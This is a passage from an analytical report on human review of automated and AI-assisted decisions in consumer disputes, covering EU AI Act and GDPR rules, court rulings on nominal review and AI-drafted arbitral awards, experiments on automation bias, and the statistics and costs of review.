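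The right to an explanation is in Article 86, in a chapter that the new date does not cover, so it seems to have applied since 2 August 2026. But it probably has no practical effect before December 2027, because it applies only to high-risk systems, and the rules that make a system high-risk do not apply until then.

If a system was on the market or in use before 2 December 2027, the Act's high-risk duties apply only if its design changes significantly on or after that date. An ADR entity could therefore avoid these duties for years by introducing new drafting software in November 2027 rather than January 2028. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed, which matters for ADR entities that are part of the state. From 20 September 2028, the 2025 directive lets parties ask for a review whether the software is old or new.

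### The classification of the three disputes

Suppose that the three disputes arise once all these rules apply, and that the software is new enough for them to cover it.

The program that refused Ines's €25 refund is not high-risk, because it follows a fixed rule and so is not AI. A language model used in its place would not be high-risk either, because the shop is not an ADR body and Annex III does not list refund decisions.

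Tomas's dispute is the only close case. The software that drafted his €300 proposal is very likely AI, and it does too much to qualify for the Article 6(3) exception. But neither side has to accept the proposal, so under the Commission's guidelines the software is not high-risk. If the scheme's rules made the proposal binding on the shop as soon as Tomas accepted it, the same software would probably be high-risk, and the ADR entity would need a competent person to oversee it. Either way, only the 2025 directive lets Tomas insist that a person review the outcome and look at his photographs.

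The fraud software that Klara's marketplace uses is probably AI and certainly profiles her, but it is not high-risk either. Annex III does not list the closure of a seller's account, and its entry on credit scoring expressly excludes systems for detecting financial fraud. The program that rejected her appeal also falls outside point 8(a), because the marketplace was judging a complaint about its own decision. Klara still has to rely on the GDPR to have a person review why the marketplace is keeping her €2,000.

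## What a human reviewer must be able to do

Klara can use the GDPR to make the marketplace assign a person to her case. But if an employee opens her file, sees the fraud software's result and clicks "confirm" ten seconds later, she is no better off than when a second program rejected her appeal. A duty of human review is of little use without a test of what the reviewer does. Data protection authorities and courts have developed one by examining what employees add to a decision that software has largely made. Courts that supervise arbitration have examined how much of the job a human decision-maker may delegate.

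### The test in data protection law

The EU's data protection authorities set the basic test in their 2018 guidelines on automated decisions (WP251). Human involvement must be more than a token gesture. The person must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data. If an employee routinely applies the software's result and never influences it, the decision is still solely automated. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note by Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), repeats the test and adds that the human must play an active part.

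A person can take part while a decision is being made or review it afterwards. *What are the ADM safeguards?*, guidance on UK law from the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, calls the first "human involvement", which can keep a decision from being solely automated, and the second "human intervention", which people can request. Under the 2018 guidelines, a reviewer who intervenes after the decision should thoroughly assess all the relevant data, including anything the affected person adds. If Klara explains that she logged in from a new phone because her old one broke, the reviewer has to take that into account.

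The test doesn't specify how long a review should take, or whether a summary of the file is enough. The Dutch data protection authority has since filled in some of the detail. It put a draft, *Consultation Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), out for comment in March 2025 and published its guidance in July. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, the guidance covers all sectors and requires reviewers to consider every relevant factor, not only those the algorithm used. In the dispute over Tomas's laptop, those factors would include the photographs.

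The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions, has published the most practical advice. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) suggests that when staff rely heavily on a system's recommendations, the organisation should treat the system as if it were deciding alone. The paper expressly offers no legal interpretation, but this suggestion fits well with the SCHUFA ruling on credit scores. In May 2026 the Supervisor added a self-assessment tool for EU institutions, *Checklist on human intervention on automated decision-making (ADM)* (2026). An ADR entity or marketplace would not break any law by ignoring it. The European Data Protection Board has promised joint guidelines with the Commission on how the AI Act and data protection law fit together, due in 2026 according to its *Annual Report 2025* (2026).

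### Uber's review teams

The best-known ruling on nominal review came on 4 April 2023, when the Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases against the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola. In one of them, four drivers, three from the UK and one from Portugal, challenged Uber's decision to shut them out of its app. Uber had accused the drivers of fraud, and they lost the income they earned through the app. There was no personal contact, according to *April 2023*, WageIndicator's summary of an Uber deactivation case.

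Uber argued that people had made the final decisions. Personnel Today reports that it said "very specific circumstances" had caused the flags on the drivers' accounts and human teams had reviewed the decisions. The lower court agreed with Uber on this point. However, according to Fountain Court (2023), the chambers of a barrister who assisted the drivers, the appeal court found on the facts that the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated.

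The court looked at what the reviews involved, so a company in Uber's position can't just show that it has a review team. It needs evidence of who read the file in individual cases, what they could see in it, and whether they considered the driver's side. Only the company is likely to have that evidence, because a driver who gets a standard message can't know how much time, if any, anyone spent on the decision.

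A consumer who gets only a symbolic review also keeps the right to a real one. Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber & Ola found to violate drivers' rights* reports that the drivers were entitled to information about the logic of the automated decisions and to meaningful human review if they objected. Klara could make the same argument if the marketplace's only review was an employee glancing at her file.

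The dispute about human reviewers concerned Uber. Ola's drivers wanted information about a fraud probability score, an earnings profile and how Ola allocated rides, according to WageIndicator. The court classed fraud probability scores as automated decisions eight months before the SCHUFA ruling.

*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023) notes that the court largely granted the drivers' requests for information. The court did not let Uber use trade secrets to withhold what drivers needed to understand the decisions, according to Eurofound's *Amsterdam Court of Appeal rules Uber violated data protection rights*. Uber had to disclose the factors behind the decisions and their general weight. In October 2023, a lower court found that Uber had not done so for two drivers. The penalties came to €584,000, according to the drivers' union ADCU in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties*.

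### How much an arbitrator may delegate

Unlike Uber's staff, an arbitrator is someone the parties have chosen to decide, and the worry is that the arbitrator will let software decide instead. The Canadian ruling that Law360 mentioned is the Quebec Superior Court's *Association des ressources intermédiaires d'hébergement du Québec (ARIHQ) c. Santé Québec* (2026). Mayer Brown's *Canadian Court Annuls Arbitral Award for Delegation to AI* (2026) calls it the first publicly reported case in which a court annulled an award because of AI-generated reasoning.

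A care home in Montreal claimed about 1.2 million Canadian dollars for places it had kept available for public patients. The contract gave it 90 days to file a notice of dispute, but it filed almost three years after the health authority's final refusal. In August 2025 the arbitrator dismissed the claim as too late. His reasoning cited one article, three court judgments and one earlier arbitration award, none of which existed. The case numbers given for the three judgments belonged to unrelated decisions.

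The health authority argued that, without expert evidence, the court could not conclude that the arbitrator had used AI. The judge disagreed, because a civil case only requires proof on the balance of probabilities. The invented sources were the only scholarship or case law behind the arbitrator's own reasoning, so the judge concluded that the arbitrator had delegated his authority and failed to review the result. The parties had to choose a new arbitrator within 60 days.

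The award may well have been right. Under Quebec law a court cannot annul an award for being wrong or unreasonable, and the judge rejected a separate argument that the 90-day limit was illegal, noting that an appeal court had accepted a similar clause. But the parties had not received a decision by the person they picked. The judge said this matters because an arbitrator must keep deliberations secret and the public needs to trust the process. Writing out the reasons also tests the decision, because a first impression sometimes proves wrong when the decision-maker tries to justify it.

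That last reason also applies to ADR entities. If software drafts both the €300 proposal and the grounds for it, Tomas's case handler does not have to check whether she could defend the amount herself.

Under the ruling, decision-makers can still use researchers, clerks, translators and notes from the parties' lawyers, and consult colleagues, as long as they stay responsible for the reasons. The judge distinguished earlier cases about Chinook, a spreadsheet tool that displays visa applications to Canadian immigration officers, because the evidence in those cases showed that the officer, not the tool, had made the decision. The judge also wrote that an award might stand if the arbitrator had used AI only slightly or on a minor issue, and that a court hearing a full appeal might uphold a correct decision despite the breach.

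The proof is the weak point, because invented citations show that the arbitrator did not check his sources but don't quite show that he left the decision to the software.

*LaPaglia v. Valve*, a Californian case against a video game company, shows how hard it can be to prove that an arbitrator relied on AI. The customer's petition of April 2025 listed unsupported statements in the award, including one about horror elements in the children's game Roblox. SVAMC's *US Court Considered whether to Vacate an Award* adds that the arbitrator had allegedly talked about using ChatGPT for writing and about wanting to finish before a trip. He issued the 29-page award 15 days after the final submissions, over the holidays. A person can easily write about two pages a day, so the timing does not prove that he used AI.

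The customer argued that the contract promised a neutral arbitrator and written reasons, and that giving the decision to AI was like giving it to an unauthorised person. Valve replied that the evidence of AI use was ChatGPT's opinion of a single paragraph. It also pointed out that the petition attributed a quotation to an 1853 judgment that does not contain it. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Iffy Claim That Arbitrator "Outsourc[ed] His Adjudicative Role to Artificial Intelligence" Dismissed* (2025), on a US law blog, traces the quotation to an old annotation.

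According to Bloomberg Government's *Robot Arbitrators Spark Conflicts Over AI in Dispute Resolution*, the court dismissed the case in December 2025 because it raised no issue of federal law and the sum in dispute was below $75,000. The court therefore never considered the question of AI. Even a good argument about delegation may go unheard when the sums are small, as they nearly always are in consumer disputes.

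### Signs of a real review

Parties can rarely prove what a reviewer was thinking, so a workable test has to rely on facts that someone else can check. The table restates the legal test as five such facts.

| The reviewer needs | Evidence of a real review | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| The whole file | A log shows that she opened the original documents | She sees only the software's summary |
| Power to change the result | Her job description says so, and she has used it | Every change needs a manager's permission |
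| Time | A daily limit on cases, and a record of time per case | Targets that reward closing cases |
| Reasons | A reply to the party's own arguments | The same standard text in every case |
| Independence | She had no part in the first outcome | The first team reviews its own work |

None of this evidence is conclusive. A log can show that the case handler opened Tomas's photographs, but not that she looked at them properly. A language model can also write a convincing reply to each of his arguments, so a reply that addresses them is weaker evidence of human review than it used to be.

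Reviewers who have the formal power to override software may not be able to use it in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's employment services used software to sort job seekers into three groups, which determined how much help they got. Advisers could override the software, but the EDPS paper describes heavy workloads, little training and local managers who discouraged or even banned changes. Requiring a written explanation only from staff who disagree with the software is a milder form of pressure. DLA Piper's *Human Oversight in Automated Decision-Making* (2026) warns that in high-volume work this can mean that software intended to support decisions effectively makes them. An ADR entity could remove the imbalance by asking for a short explanation whether the reviewer agrees or disagrees.

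The EDPS checklist recommends that more than one person independently check high-stakes decisions, and gives the withdrawal of funds as an example. Adding a second employee does not make the review independent if both work for a fraud team whose bonus depends on preventing losses, because neither has much reason to release Klara's €2,000. The checklist also suggests testing staff from time to time on cases without the software's help, which would show whether they still have the competence the legal test requires.

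The checklist's most useful idea may be to test reviewers with planted mistakes. An ADR entity could slip 20 drafts with errors, such as a wrong purchase date or a missing exhibit, into a reviewer's queue and count how many she catches. This tests the review itself, whereas logs and job descriptions only help show whether the conditions for it are in place. The entity would have to make sure that none of the faulty drafts reached a real party.

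Time is the easiest of the five to check. Suppose a reviewer has to clear 200 cases in a seven-hour day. With no breaks, she has 2 minutes and 6 seconds per case. If she needs 30 seconds to open the file and another 30 to record the result, she has just over a minute to think. At ten minutes per case she could handle 42, and the organisation would need five people to review all 200.

Two minutes may be enough for some disputes. Ines's reviewer only has to compare the delivery date with the promised one, while Tomas's reviewer has to read two accounts of how a screen broke, study the photographs and decide whom to believe. An average can therefore mislead in both directions. A reviewer who spends one minute each on 180 simple cases has 240 minutes left for the other 20, or 12 minutes each, which seems reasonable. Detecting this requires a record of time per case rather than a daily total.

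### A fresh decision or a check for errors

Even with enough time and authority, a reviewer needs to know whether to decide the case afresh or only check the first decision for obvious errors. Article 22 and the 2025 directive leave this open.

The outcome of Tomas's case could easily depend on whether the reviewer only checks for obvious errors or decides afresh. Awarding €300 for a €900 laptop doesn't look absurd, the arithmetic is right and the grounds mention similar cases, so a reviewer checking for obvious errors would probably confirm the decision. A reviewer deciding afresh would have to work out who broke the screen, and might well award €900 or nothing.

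Checking a decision for errors can be faster than deciding the case afresh. If it takes two minutes instead of ten, one person can review 210 cases a day rather than 42. It also protects the party that won the first time. Where the amount is a matter of judgement, two careful people might arrive at €250 and €350, and replacing one figure with the other doesn't correct an error. Parties who know that every review decides the case afresh may request one just to try for a better result.

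A reviewer who defers to the first outcome needs a reason to trust it. Quebec's courts don't review the merits of an arbitration award because the parties agreed to accept the arbitrator's findings. When software has produced the outcome and nobody has read the file, there is no human judgement to defer to. The reviewer must also look for errors other than faults in the program. The shop's program applied its rule to Ines correctly, because a delivery scan existed, so a reviewer who only checks whether the program worked as designed will refuse her refund again.

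The 2018 guidelines call for a thorough assessment of all the relevant data, which suggests that the reviewer should decide the case afresh, at least for decisions under Article 22. That seems right whenever the reviewer is the first person to read the file. If a case handler has already studied it and given her own reasons, a check for errors is easier to defend. An organisation can also save time by deciding afresh only what the party disputes. Tomas and the shop agree on the laptop's price and date of purchase, so the reviewer can concentrate on the screen.

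### With or without the software's answer

The other choice is whether the reviewer should see the software's answer before forming her own view. In the AI Arbitrator's procedure, the arbitrator sees it beforehand. Under the alternative, Tomas's case handler would read the file and write down a provisional figure before opening the software's proposal.

Hiding the answer can help because people tend to drift towards it. A case handler who sees €300 first may raise it to €350 and feel she has reviewed the case. If she had written down €700 beforehand, she would have to explain the €400 gap, either by finding a fault in the proposal or by admitting that she had missed something. The EDPS paper reports that some radiology workflows encourage doctors to judge first for this reason. Recording both answers also gives the organisation reliable figures on how often its staff and software disagree.

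There are also good arguments for showing the reviewer the software's answer. The software may have detected something in a long file that a tired reader would miss. A reviewer who knows how it reached its answer can look for the fault directly, and can report it if the same fault is likely to affect other people. When a party asks for a review, the complaint is usually about a particular outcome. Tomas will write that €300 is too little, and the reviewer can't answer him without knowing how the software arrived at that figure.

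A reviewer who reaches her own decision before seeing the software's keeps most of both benefits, though the review takes some extra time. This works best when a human approves the decision before anyone outside has seen an outcome. For review on request, a colleague would have to remove the figure from the party's letter, which is probably worth doing only when a lot is at stake. The reviewer also has to work from the original documents, because a summary by the same software could leave out the photographs, and hiding the €300 would then achieve little.

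## Whether human review corrects automated errors

A human reviewer can miss the software's mistake or replace a correct outcome with a wrong one, even with the whole file, enough time and the power to change the result. Researchers have measured both problems, though mostly in hiring, lending, welfare advice and debt collection rather than in consumer disputes.

### Green's critique and the replies to it

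In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), Ben Green of the University of Michigan surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms and found two flaws. First, people oversee algorithms poorly, accepting bad advice and overriding good advice. Second, promising human oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty algorithm, and lets the agency and the vendor avoid responsibility when the algorithm harms someone.

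The second flaw could easily appear in consumer redress. An ADR entity with poor drafting software could answer every criticism by saying that the parties can ask for a person, which leaves the consumer to notice the mistake and act on it. Green would instead put the burden on the institution by requiring an agency first to justify using the algorithm and produce evidence that its form of human oversight works. The public would then have to be able to review and approve the plan before the agency adopted it.

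Others think oversight is worth improving. In *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* (The Parliament Magazine), researchers concede that oversight often fails. In their own experiment, people did not learn to disregard poor recommendations, even after several rounds and an explanation of how the algorithm worked. But they also cite UK child welfare experts who corrected wrong algorithmic advice, and conclude that the law should require tests of oversight. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) treats oversight as effective if it reduces risk, and argues that whether it works depends on the system's design, the overseer and the working conditions.

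These replies are closer to Green's position than they first appear, since he also wants evidence that oversight works. He also blames working conditions. In *Green*, a University of Michigan news item (Hindi, 2025), he says that overseers often have many cases and a tight schedule. The remaining disagreement is about what to do when oversight fails a test. Green's approach would keep the algorithm out of use, while the others would presumably try to fix the oversight first.

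His critique also applies more to routine checks of every draft than to review on request. When Tomas objects to the €300 proposal for his laptop, he tells the reviewer to look at the photographs. An overseer who checks every draft gets no such hint. None of the experiments below included a complaint from the person affected, so they are better evidence about human approval than about review on request.

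### What happens when people check a machine's advice

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues) reports an experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre with 1,411 hiring and banking professionals in Germany and Italy in the summer of 2023. Each professional saw twelve pairs of applicants and chose whom to hire or lend to. The applicants were 528 members of the public who had added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much borrowed money to return. The professionals earned more if the person they chose had solved more sums or repaid more.

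One group of professionals decided alone, while the others saw a program's grades for each applicant. One version of the program ignored gender and nationality. The other used both and favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans. The researchers told participants who saw grades which version they had, and warned those with the second that relying on it could lead them to discriminate.

The professionals followed the discriminatory version as readily as the fair one. Those who decided alone tended to favour women, but those given the discriminatory version favoured men. That version also pushed their choices against Italians. The fair version removed the gender bias but not the nationality bias.

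Yet the professionals did not follow either version closely. Even when the program graded one applicant well above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most would have earned significantly more by accepting every recommendation, but the professionals overrode the program so often that they earned no more than the group without software. Their overrides also did not stop the discrimination.

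The program was a random forest, an older technique that combines many simple decision trees, so its accuracy is weak evidence of how accurate current AI is. How professionals treat advice probably changes more slowly than the technology does. In interviews afterwards, participants put their company's interests above their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override the program. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025), the Commission's summary of the study, recommends monitoring outcomes and giving decision-makers data on their own performance. A case handler at an ADR entity might, for example, learn which of her changes a colleague agreed with on a second reading.

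People follow advice more closely in other settings. HCAMag's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* describes a University of Washington experiment in which people used a simulated AI to help choose candidates to interview, and their choices reflected its racial preferences. The qualified candidates had equal credentials, so the participants had little reason to reject the AI's choice. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment in which 2,784 people checked AI suggestions for labelling data. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion if correcting it took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI.

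### Welfare advisers and a chatbot with planted errors

In *LLMs in social services*, Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026) wrote a chatbot's answers in advance to separate the effects of good and bad advice, which is hard to do when a real system provides both. Between May and July 2025, they gave 125 caseworkers from non-profits in Los Angeles a test of 45 multiple-choice questions on food benefits and asked them not to look anything up. The caseworkers had about four years' experience on average. A control group of 31 worked alone. The other 94 saw a chatbot suggestion with every question, and the researchers varied the share of correct suggestions from 53% to 100%.

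The caseworkers without a chatbot answered 49% of the questions correctly. The questions were deliberately difficult, based on mistakes that government staff make in real benefit cases. Caseworkers scored 76% with the best chatbots, which were right at least 96% of the time, and 57% with the worst.

Wrong suggestions from the chatbot reduced the caseworkers' accuracy most on the easy questions, where it fell by two-thirds. People working alone were most likely to get these questions right. This is an especially harmful form of automation bias, because the suggestions led caseworkers to give wrong answers where they would have done better without help.

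But caseworkers also rejected good advice. On the hardest questions, those who saw only correct suggestions scored 65%, far above the control group's 22%. They would have scored 100% by copying the chatbot, but they had no way to check its answers and presumably little reason to trust them.

The researchers planted the errors, so the result does not depend on how good any particular model was in 2025. There are still reasons for caution, because participants answered multiple-choice questions rather than handling clients' cases, and 37% of them failed an attention check. The researchers kept those who failed in the main analysis because caseworkers are often distracted at work too. Participants who passed showed similar patterns.

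### Law students and unpaid debts

A tool that showed people where to look produced better results. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, worked with the Superior Court of Los Angeles on debt collection cases. In a default judgment, the court rules for the creditor because the debtor never answered. Someone at the court still has to check that the creditor's papers meet the legal requirements, such as proof of the balance and a last payment recent enough that the claim is within the legal time limit.

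The researchers built an AI assistant with GPT-4.1, a model from April 2025. For each requirement, it recommends "satisfied" or "not satisfied" and links to the supporting passages in the file. After 80 minutes of training, 66 law students reviewed 12 cases each, with up to ten minutes per case. Only some had the AI assistant. The correct answers came from law student research assistants, three of whom had independently checked each case.

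Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on the average requirement and took about a quarter less time. They caught most of the assistant's mistakes but accepted some errors that unaided students had avoided.

When students checked the last payment date, the assistant helped mainly by reducing wrongful rejections. Of the 204 reviews, 32 involved a real defect. Students without the assistant caught 91% of these defects, but fewer than half of their rejections were correct. Based on the published rates, they rejected about 42 valid files, compared with about 23 for students with the assistant.

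Overall accuracy would not have shown this. Someone who accepted all 204 files without opening them would have been right about the payment date 84% of the time, compared with 78% for the unaided students. But that person would have missed every defect, including claims that were too old to bring. An organisation that tests its reviewers should count missed errors and false alarms separately, because they harm different people.

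### When a reviewer makes a good system worse

The two experiments can be compared on whether people with software did better than the software would have done alone.

| Task | People alone | Software alone | People with software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benefit questions, weak chatbot | 49% | 53–73% | 57% |
| Benefit questions, medium chatbot | 49% | 80–93% | 73% |
| Benefit questions, strong chatbot | 49% | 96–100% | 76% |
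| Debt cases, last payment date | 78% | 87% | 88% |
| Debt cases, balance owed | 86% | 94% | 95% |
| Debt cases, sum requested matches complaint | 90% | 93% | 91% |

In every row, people did better with software than without it. But in the benefits test, their final answers were worse than the chatbot's whenever the chatbot was good. In the debt cases, students using the software usually did about as well as the software alone or slightly better, although the differences were too small to rule out chance. The software alone did best at matching the sum requested with the complaint.

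The contrast probably arose because the law students could check the advice. They saw a quotation and the page it came from, whereas the caseworkers saw only an answer. The assistant's largest gains in accuracy came on requirements that meant searching many pages for one fact. Confirming a date on page 31 is quicker than finding it. Tomas's dispute is less suited to this kind of help because the file doesn't record who broke the screen.

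Whether a reviewer improves a system also depends on how accurate the system already is. Suppose an ADR entity's reviewer corrects 60% of the software's mistakes but spoils 4% of its correct outcomes. If the software gets 900 of 1,000 cases right, she corrects 60 mistakes and introduces 36, which leaves 924 correct outcomes. If an upgrade raises the software to 950 and her rates stay the same, she corrects 30 mistakes and introduces 38, which leaves 942 correct outcomes, eight fewer than the software would produce alone.

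This problem grows as AI improves, and models in late 2026 are well ahead of GPT-4.1. But an ADR entity needs accuracy figures for its own software on its own cases, because a leading model's good results on legal tests don't show that the entity's software is right 95% of the time. Nava, the company whose chatbot inspired the benefits experiment, had a system that answered 85% of the study's questions correctly, and an ADR entity may well use something older or cheaper.

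Reviewers also make mistakes, so changing an automated decision may not correct it. *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration* (Magesh, Martin and colleagues, 2026) cites estimates that 20–40% of decisions in a US workers' compensation system contain errors and that 44% of denials of food benefits are wrong. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI and judges, reports that judges' decisions move towards figures they have seen, and that asylum outcomes vary enormously between judges even when cases are randomly assigned. The review also finds that judges frequently override algorithms, but only some do better than the algorithm.

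One remedy for reviewer error is to have several people review the same case. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) compared trained content moderation reviewers' decisions with experts' final judgements, using a score that combines missed violations and false alarms. In both policy areas, a majority vote of three reviewers scored about three points higher than a single reviewer. A majority vote of three language models scored within two points of the single reviewer. Having three people review every €25 parcel claim would cost far too much, but having them review a sample would show an organisation how reliable its reviewers are.

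### Faster work and better decisions

Language models can also help reviewers without changing how many errors they make. Magesh and colleagues tested this with Colorado's unemployment office, where adjudicators must send questions to workers and employers who disagree about why a job ended. The researchers trained models on past claims to suggest topics and draft those questions, then compared adjudicators who had the tool with those who did not.

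In the experiment, adjudicators without the tool did just as well as those who used it, and were just as fast. Those without it may have taken more care than usual because they knew their work would be graded. The staff liked the tool, and the questions it helped them write were substantially better than those in old files. Most agencies would probably have bought it on that evidence. The tool may have made different adjudicators' work more alike. It used models that the state could run on its own systems, so the result doesn't rule out a gain from stronger ones.

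The same caution applies to the debt study, where even the students working without software rejected more bad claims than the court had. They had a checklist and ten minutes, while the court's research attorneys have about four minutes per case. An ADR entity that introduces software and a checklist together could easily credit the software with the checklist's benefits.

Speed is easier to demonstrate than accuracy. In *Courts of Tomorrow*, Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash (2026) randomly assigned 1,559 Pakistani judges to receive an AI assistant with training on how to use it, the assistant with only general training, or general training alone. The Decoder's *An AI system helped Pakistani judges clear massive backlogs* reports that the assistant ran on GPT-4 and that judges trained to use it resolved more cases. That is a benefit in a country with 2.26 million pending cases, but it does not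 show how many cases were resolved correctly.

### Reversals at Appeals Centre Europe

Most field data on reviews requested by users come from social media. Under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, users can take a dispute over a moderation decision to a certified body outside the courts. One such body, Appeals Centre Europe, covers Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, YouTube and others, and reports its results in its *Transparency Report* (2026). Its staff check whether the platform followed its own rules, but the outcome does not bind the platform.

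Between April 2025 and March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe received more than 24,000 disputes, of which about 12,400 were eligible. It made about 10,300 decisions, after an average of 65 days. In 72% of them, the user won by default because the platform did not supply the content, so reviewers could examine the content in only about 2,900 cases.

| What the user disputed | Decisions after seeing the content | Platform overruled |
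|---|---|---|
| The platform left reported content up | Over 2,100 | 63% |
| The platform removed the user's content | Nearly 600 | 52% |
| The platform suspended an account | Fewer than 150 | 35% |

Overall, reviewers reversed 59% of the decisions they examined. Counting defaults as reversals raises the rate to 88%, but that figure mostly measures how often platforms failed to send the content, which does not show whether the original decisions were right. Even the 59% may be skewed, because the cases in which a platform finds and sends the content may differ from the rest.

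Klara's case most closely resembles the disputes about suspended accounts. Users submitted more than 5,000 eligible disputes of this kind, but platforms rarely supplied the post behind the suspension. Meta did so in fewer than 100 of over 4,600 cases. A seller in Klara's position would therefore probably have won by default, but nobody would have established whether she had broken a rule, and she would have had no guarantee of getting her account back.

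Appeals Centre Europe does not separate automated decisions from those made by platforms' employees, so these figures do not measure the accuracy of software alone. They also do not show how many errors the review corrected in practice. Three organisations that campaign against hate speech or work on online safety and media diversity received more than 1,000 decisions on content that platforms had left up. Appeals Centre Europe knows of only a handful that the platforms carried out.

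There seem to be no comparable figures for ADR entities or ombudsman services that use software to handle consumer complaints about online purchases, and the 2025 directive does not require such figures.

### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

A reversal rate is the share of reviewed outcomes that the reviewer changes. An error rate is the share of all outcomes that are wrong. The two can differ greatly because the people who ask for a review are not a random sample.

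Suppose a marketplace's software closes 10,000 accounts for fraud and is wrong about 500 of them. Of the sellers who appeal, 100 are honest and 100 are fraudsters. A reviewer who makes no mistakes reopens only the honest sellers' accounts, so the reversal rate is 50%, even though the software was wrong about only 5% of the accounts it closed. The other 400 honest sellers remain locked out, and the marketplace can't identify them unless someone checks the closures that nobody appealed.

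If the reviewer barely looks at the files and reopens four accounts, the reversal rate falls to 2%, and the marketplace can present this as proof of excellent software. A low rate alone cannot show whether the software is accurate or the review is poor.

The reversal rate can also depend heavily on who files the disputes. About half of the decisions that Appeals Centre Europe made after seeing the content were about reported hate speech that platforms had left up, and it overruled the platform in 70% of those. Without them, the overall reversal rate would be 48% instead of 59%. Many of the hate speech disputes came from organisations that file in bulk and know the rules well. The Slovak group digiQ won 84% of its reviewed disputes, probably because it chose them carefully and because platforms moderate Slovak content poorly.

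A random sample is a better way to measure errors. Worledge and colleagues checked 188 debt cases in which the Los Angeles court had granted a default judgment. They found that 4% had defects that should have prevented judgment, 10% should have led to a smaller sum, and 32% contained mistakes that the creditor should have corrected first. In a subset of 92 cases selected only because the creditor had requested judgment, the court had rejected none on the grounds the researchers checked, although six had defects serious enough for rejection. People made these decisions, and a court that reviewed only its rejections would have missed the errors.

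US unemployment offices audit a random selection of decisions every quarter. An ADR entity could do the same with a few dozen automated outcomes, including some that nobody disputed.

### How many people ask

Review on request can correct only the mistakes that someone disputes. Worledge and colleagues cite figures showing that only 6% of defendants in debt collection cases at the Los Angeles court respond, even though a creditor who wins can take part of their wages. Answering a lawsuit is harder than clicking "request review", so the figure does not apply directly to ADR, but it shows that high stakes alone do not make people defend themselves.

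The number of disputes can also rise quickly once people know about a procedure. Appeals Centre Europe received nine times as many eligible disputes in March 2026 as in April 2025, partly because it had started to accept new kinds of dispute and organisations were filing in bulk. It still complains that platforms do too little to tell users that such bodies exist. Its figures cannot show what share of users with grounds for a dispute filed one, because nobody knows how many had grounds.

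Staff at the Los Angeles court check every request for a default judgment, whether or not the debtor asks for a review. This is close to human approval, but the staff spend four minutes on each case and still miss serious defects.

### Reasons for review other than accuracy

A review can be worth having even if it corrects few errors. *Better together*, an article on human oversight under the AI Act, links oversight to fairness, meaning accountability and empathy as well as freedom from discrimination. People may want someone to listen to them, someone to answer for the decision, or assurance that they can trust the system. A review can provide one of these without the others.

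Being heard means that a person considers what the party has to say. If a reviewer studies Tomas's photographs and explains why they do not show how the screen broke, Tomas may find the €300 easier to accept, even though the outcome is the same. By contrast, the users of Appeals Centre Europe who won by default got a decision in their favour without anyone examining their case, and every week some of them write to complain. Part of their frustration must come from accounts that remain suspended, so this is only weak evidence that people value a hearing for its own sake.

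Empathy can conflict with consistency. In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) gave GPT-4o, a 2024 model, a simulated war crimes appeal that researchers had earlier given to 31 US federal judges. Precedent strongly affected the model's decisions, but how sympathetically the case portrayed the defendant did not. A consumer with a sympathetic story might therefore prefer a human reviewer, while the trader might prefer the software.

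Accountability requires someone who can explain the outcome and correct it. A named reviewer helps, but Green's second objection fully applies here. If the case handler has two minutes per file and cannot inspect the software, signing the decision makes her answerable for mistakes she could not have found. The ADR entity that chose the software and set her workload should be answerable too.

Trust is the least reliable of these aims, because people can trust a review that does not work. An organisation could satisfy most of its customers by having a named employee send a polite letter that leaves the decision unchanged. The Colorado adjudicators rated their tool highly although it made no measurable difference to quality or speed. None of these experiments measured whether human review felt fairer to the people affected by the decisions, and that would not show whether it corrected mistakes.

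Human review can give people a hearing without making decisions less accurate if the reviewer's powers fit the reason for the review. The rules might require a reviewer to hear every party who asks, but let her change a decision made by well-tested software only when she can identify something it missed or misread. A person would still look at Tomas's photographs, and the shop would have some protection against a reviewer who changed the decision only because she felt sorry for him.

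## Choosing which cases go to a person

EU law sets only a minimum for human review. An ADR entity must have a person review a software-assisted outcome if a party asks, and a company needs an exception under Article 22 GDPR to let software alone make a significant decision about someone. ADR entities and companies may send more cases to people than the law requires. They can wait for a party to ask, pick cases at random, or choose them by the sum at stake, the software's confidence, how unusual the case is, or how vulnerable the consumer is.

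### When a review is worth its cost

Suppose that software gets a share p of outcomes wrong, and that a share q would still be wrong after a person had reviewed them all. A wrong outcome causes harm h and a review costs c, both in euros. Without review, the average harm per case is ph. With review, it is qh, and the organisation also pays c. Review therefore pays when

(p − q)h > c

In an invented example, the error rate is 8% without review (p) and 3% with it (q), and each review costs €12 (c). Review lowers the error rate by five percentage points, so it is worth its cost when a wrong outcome does more than €12 ÷ 0.05 = €240 of harm. Reviewing 10,000 cases would cost €120,000 and cut wrong outcomes from 800 to 300, which is also €240 for each error avoided.

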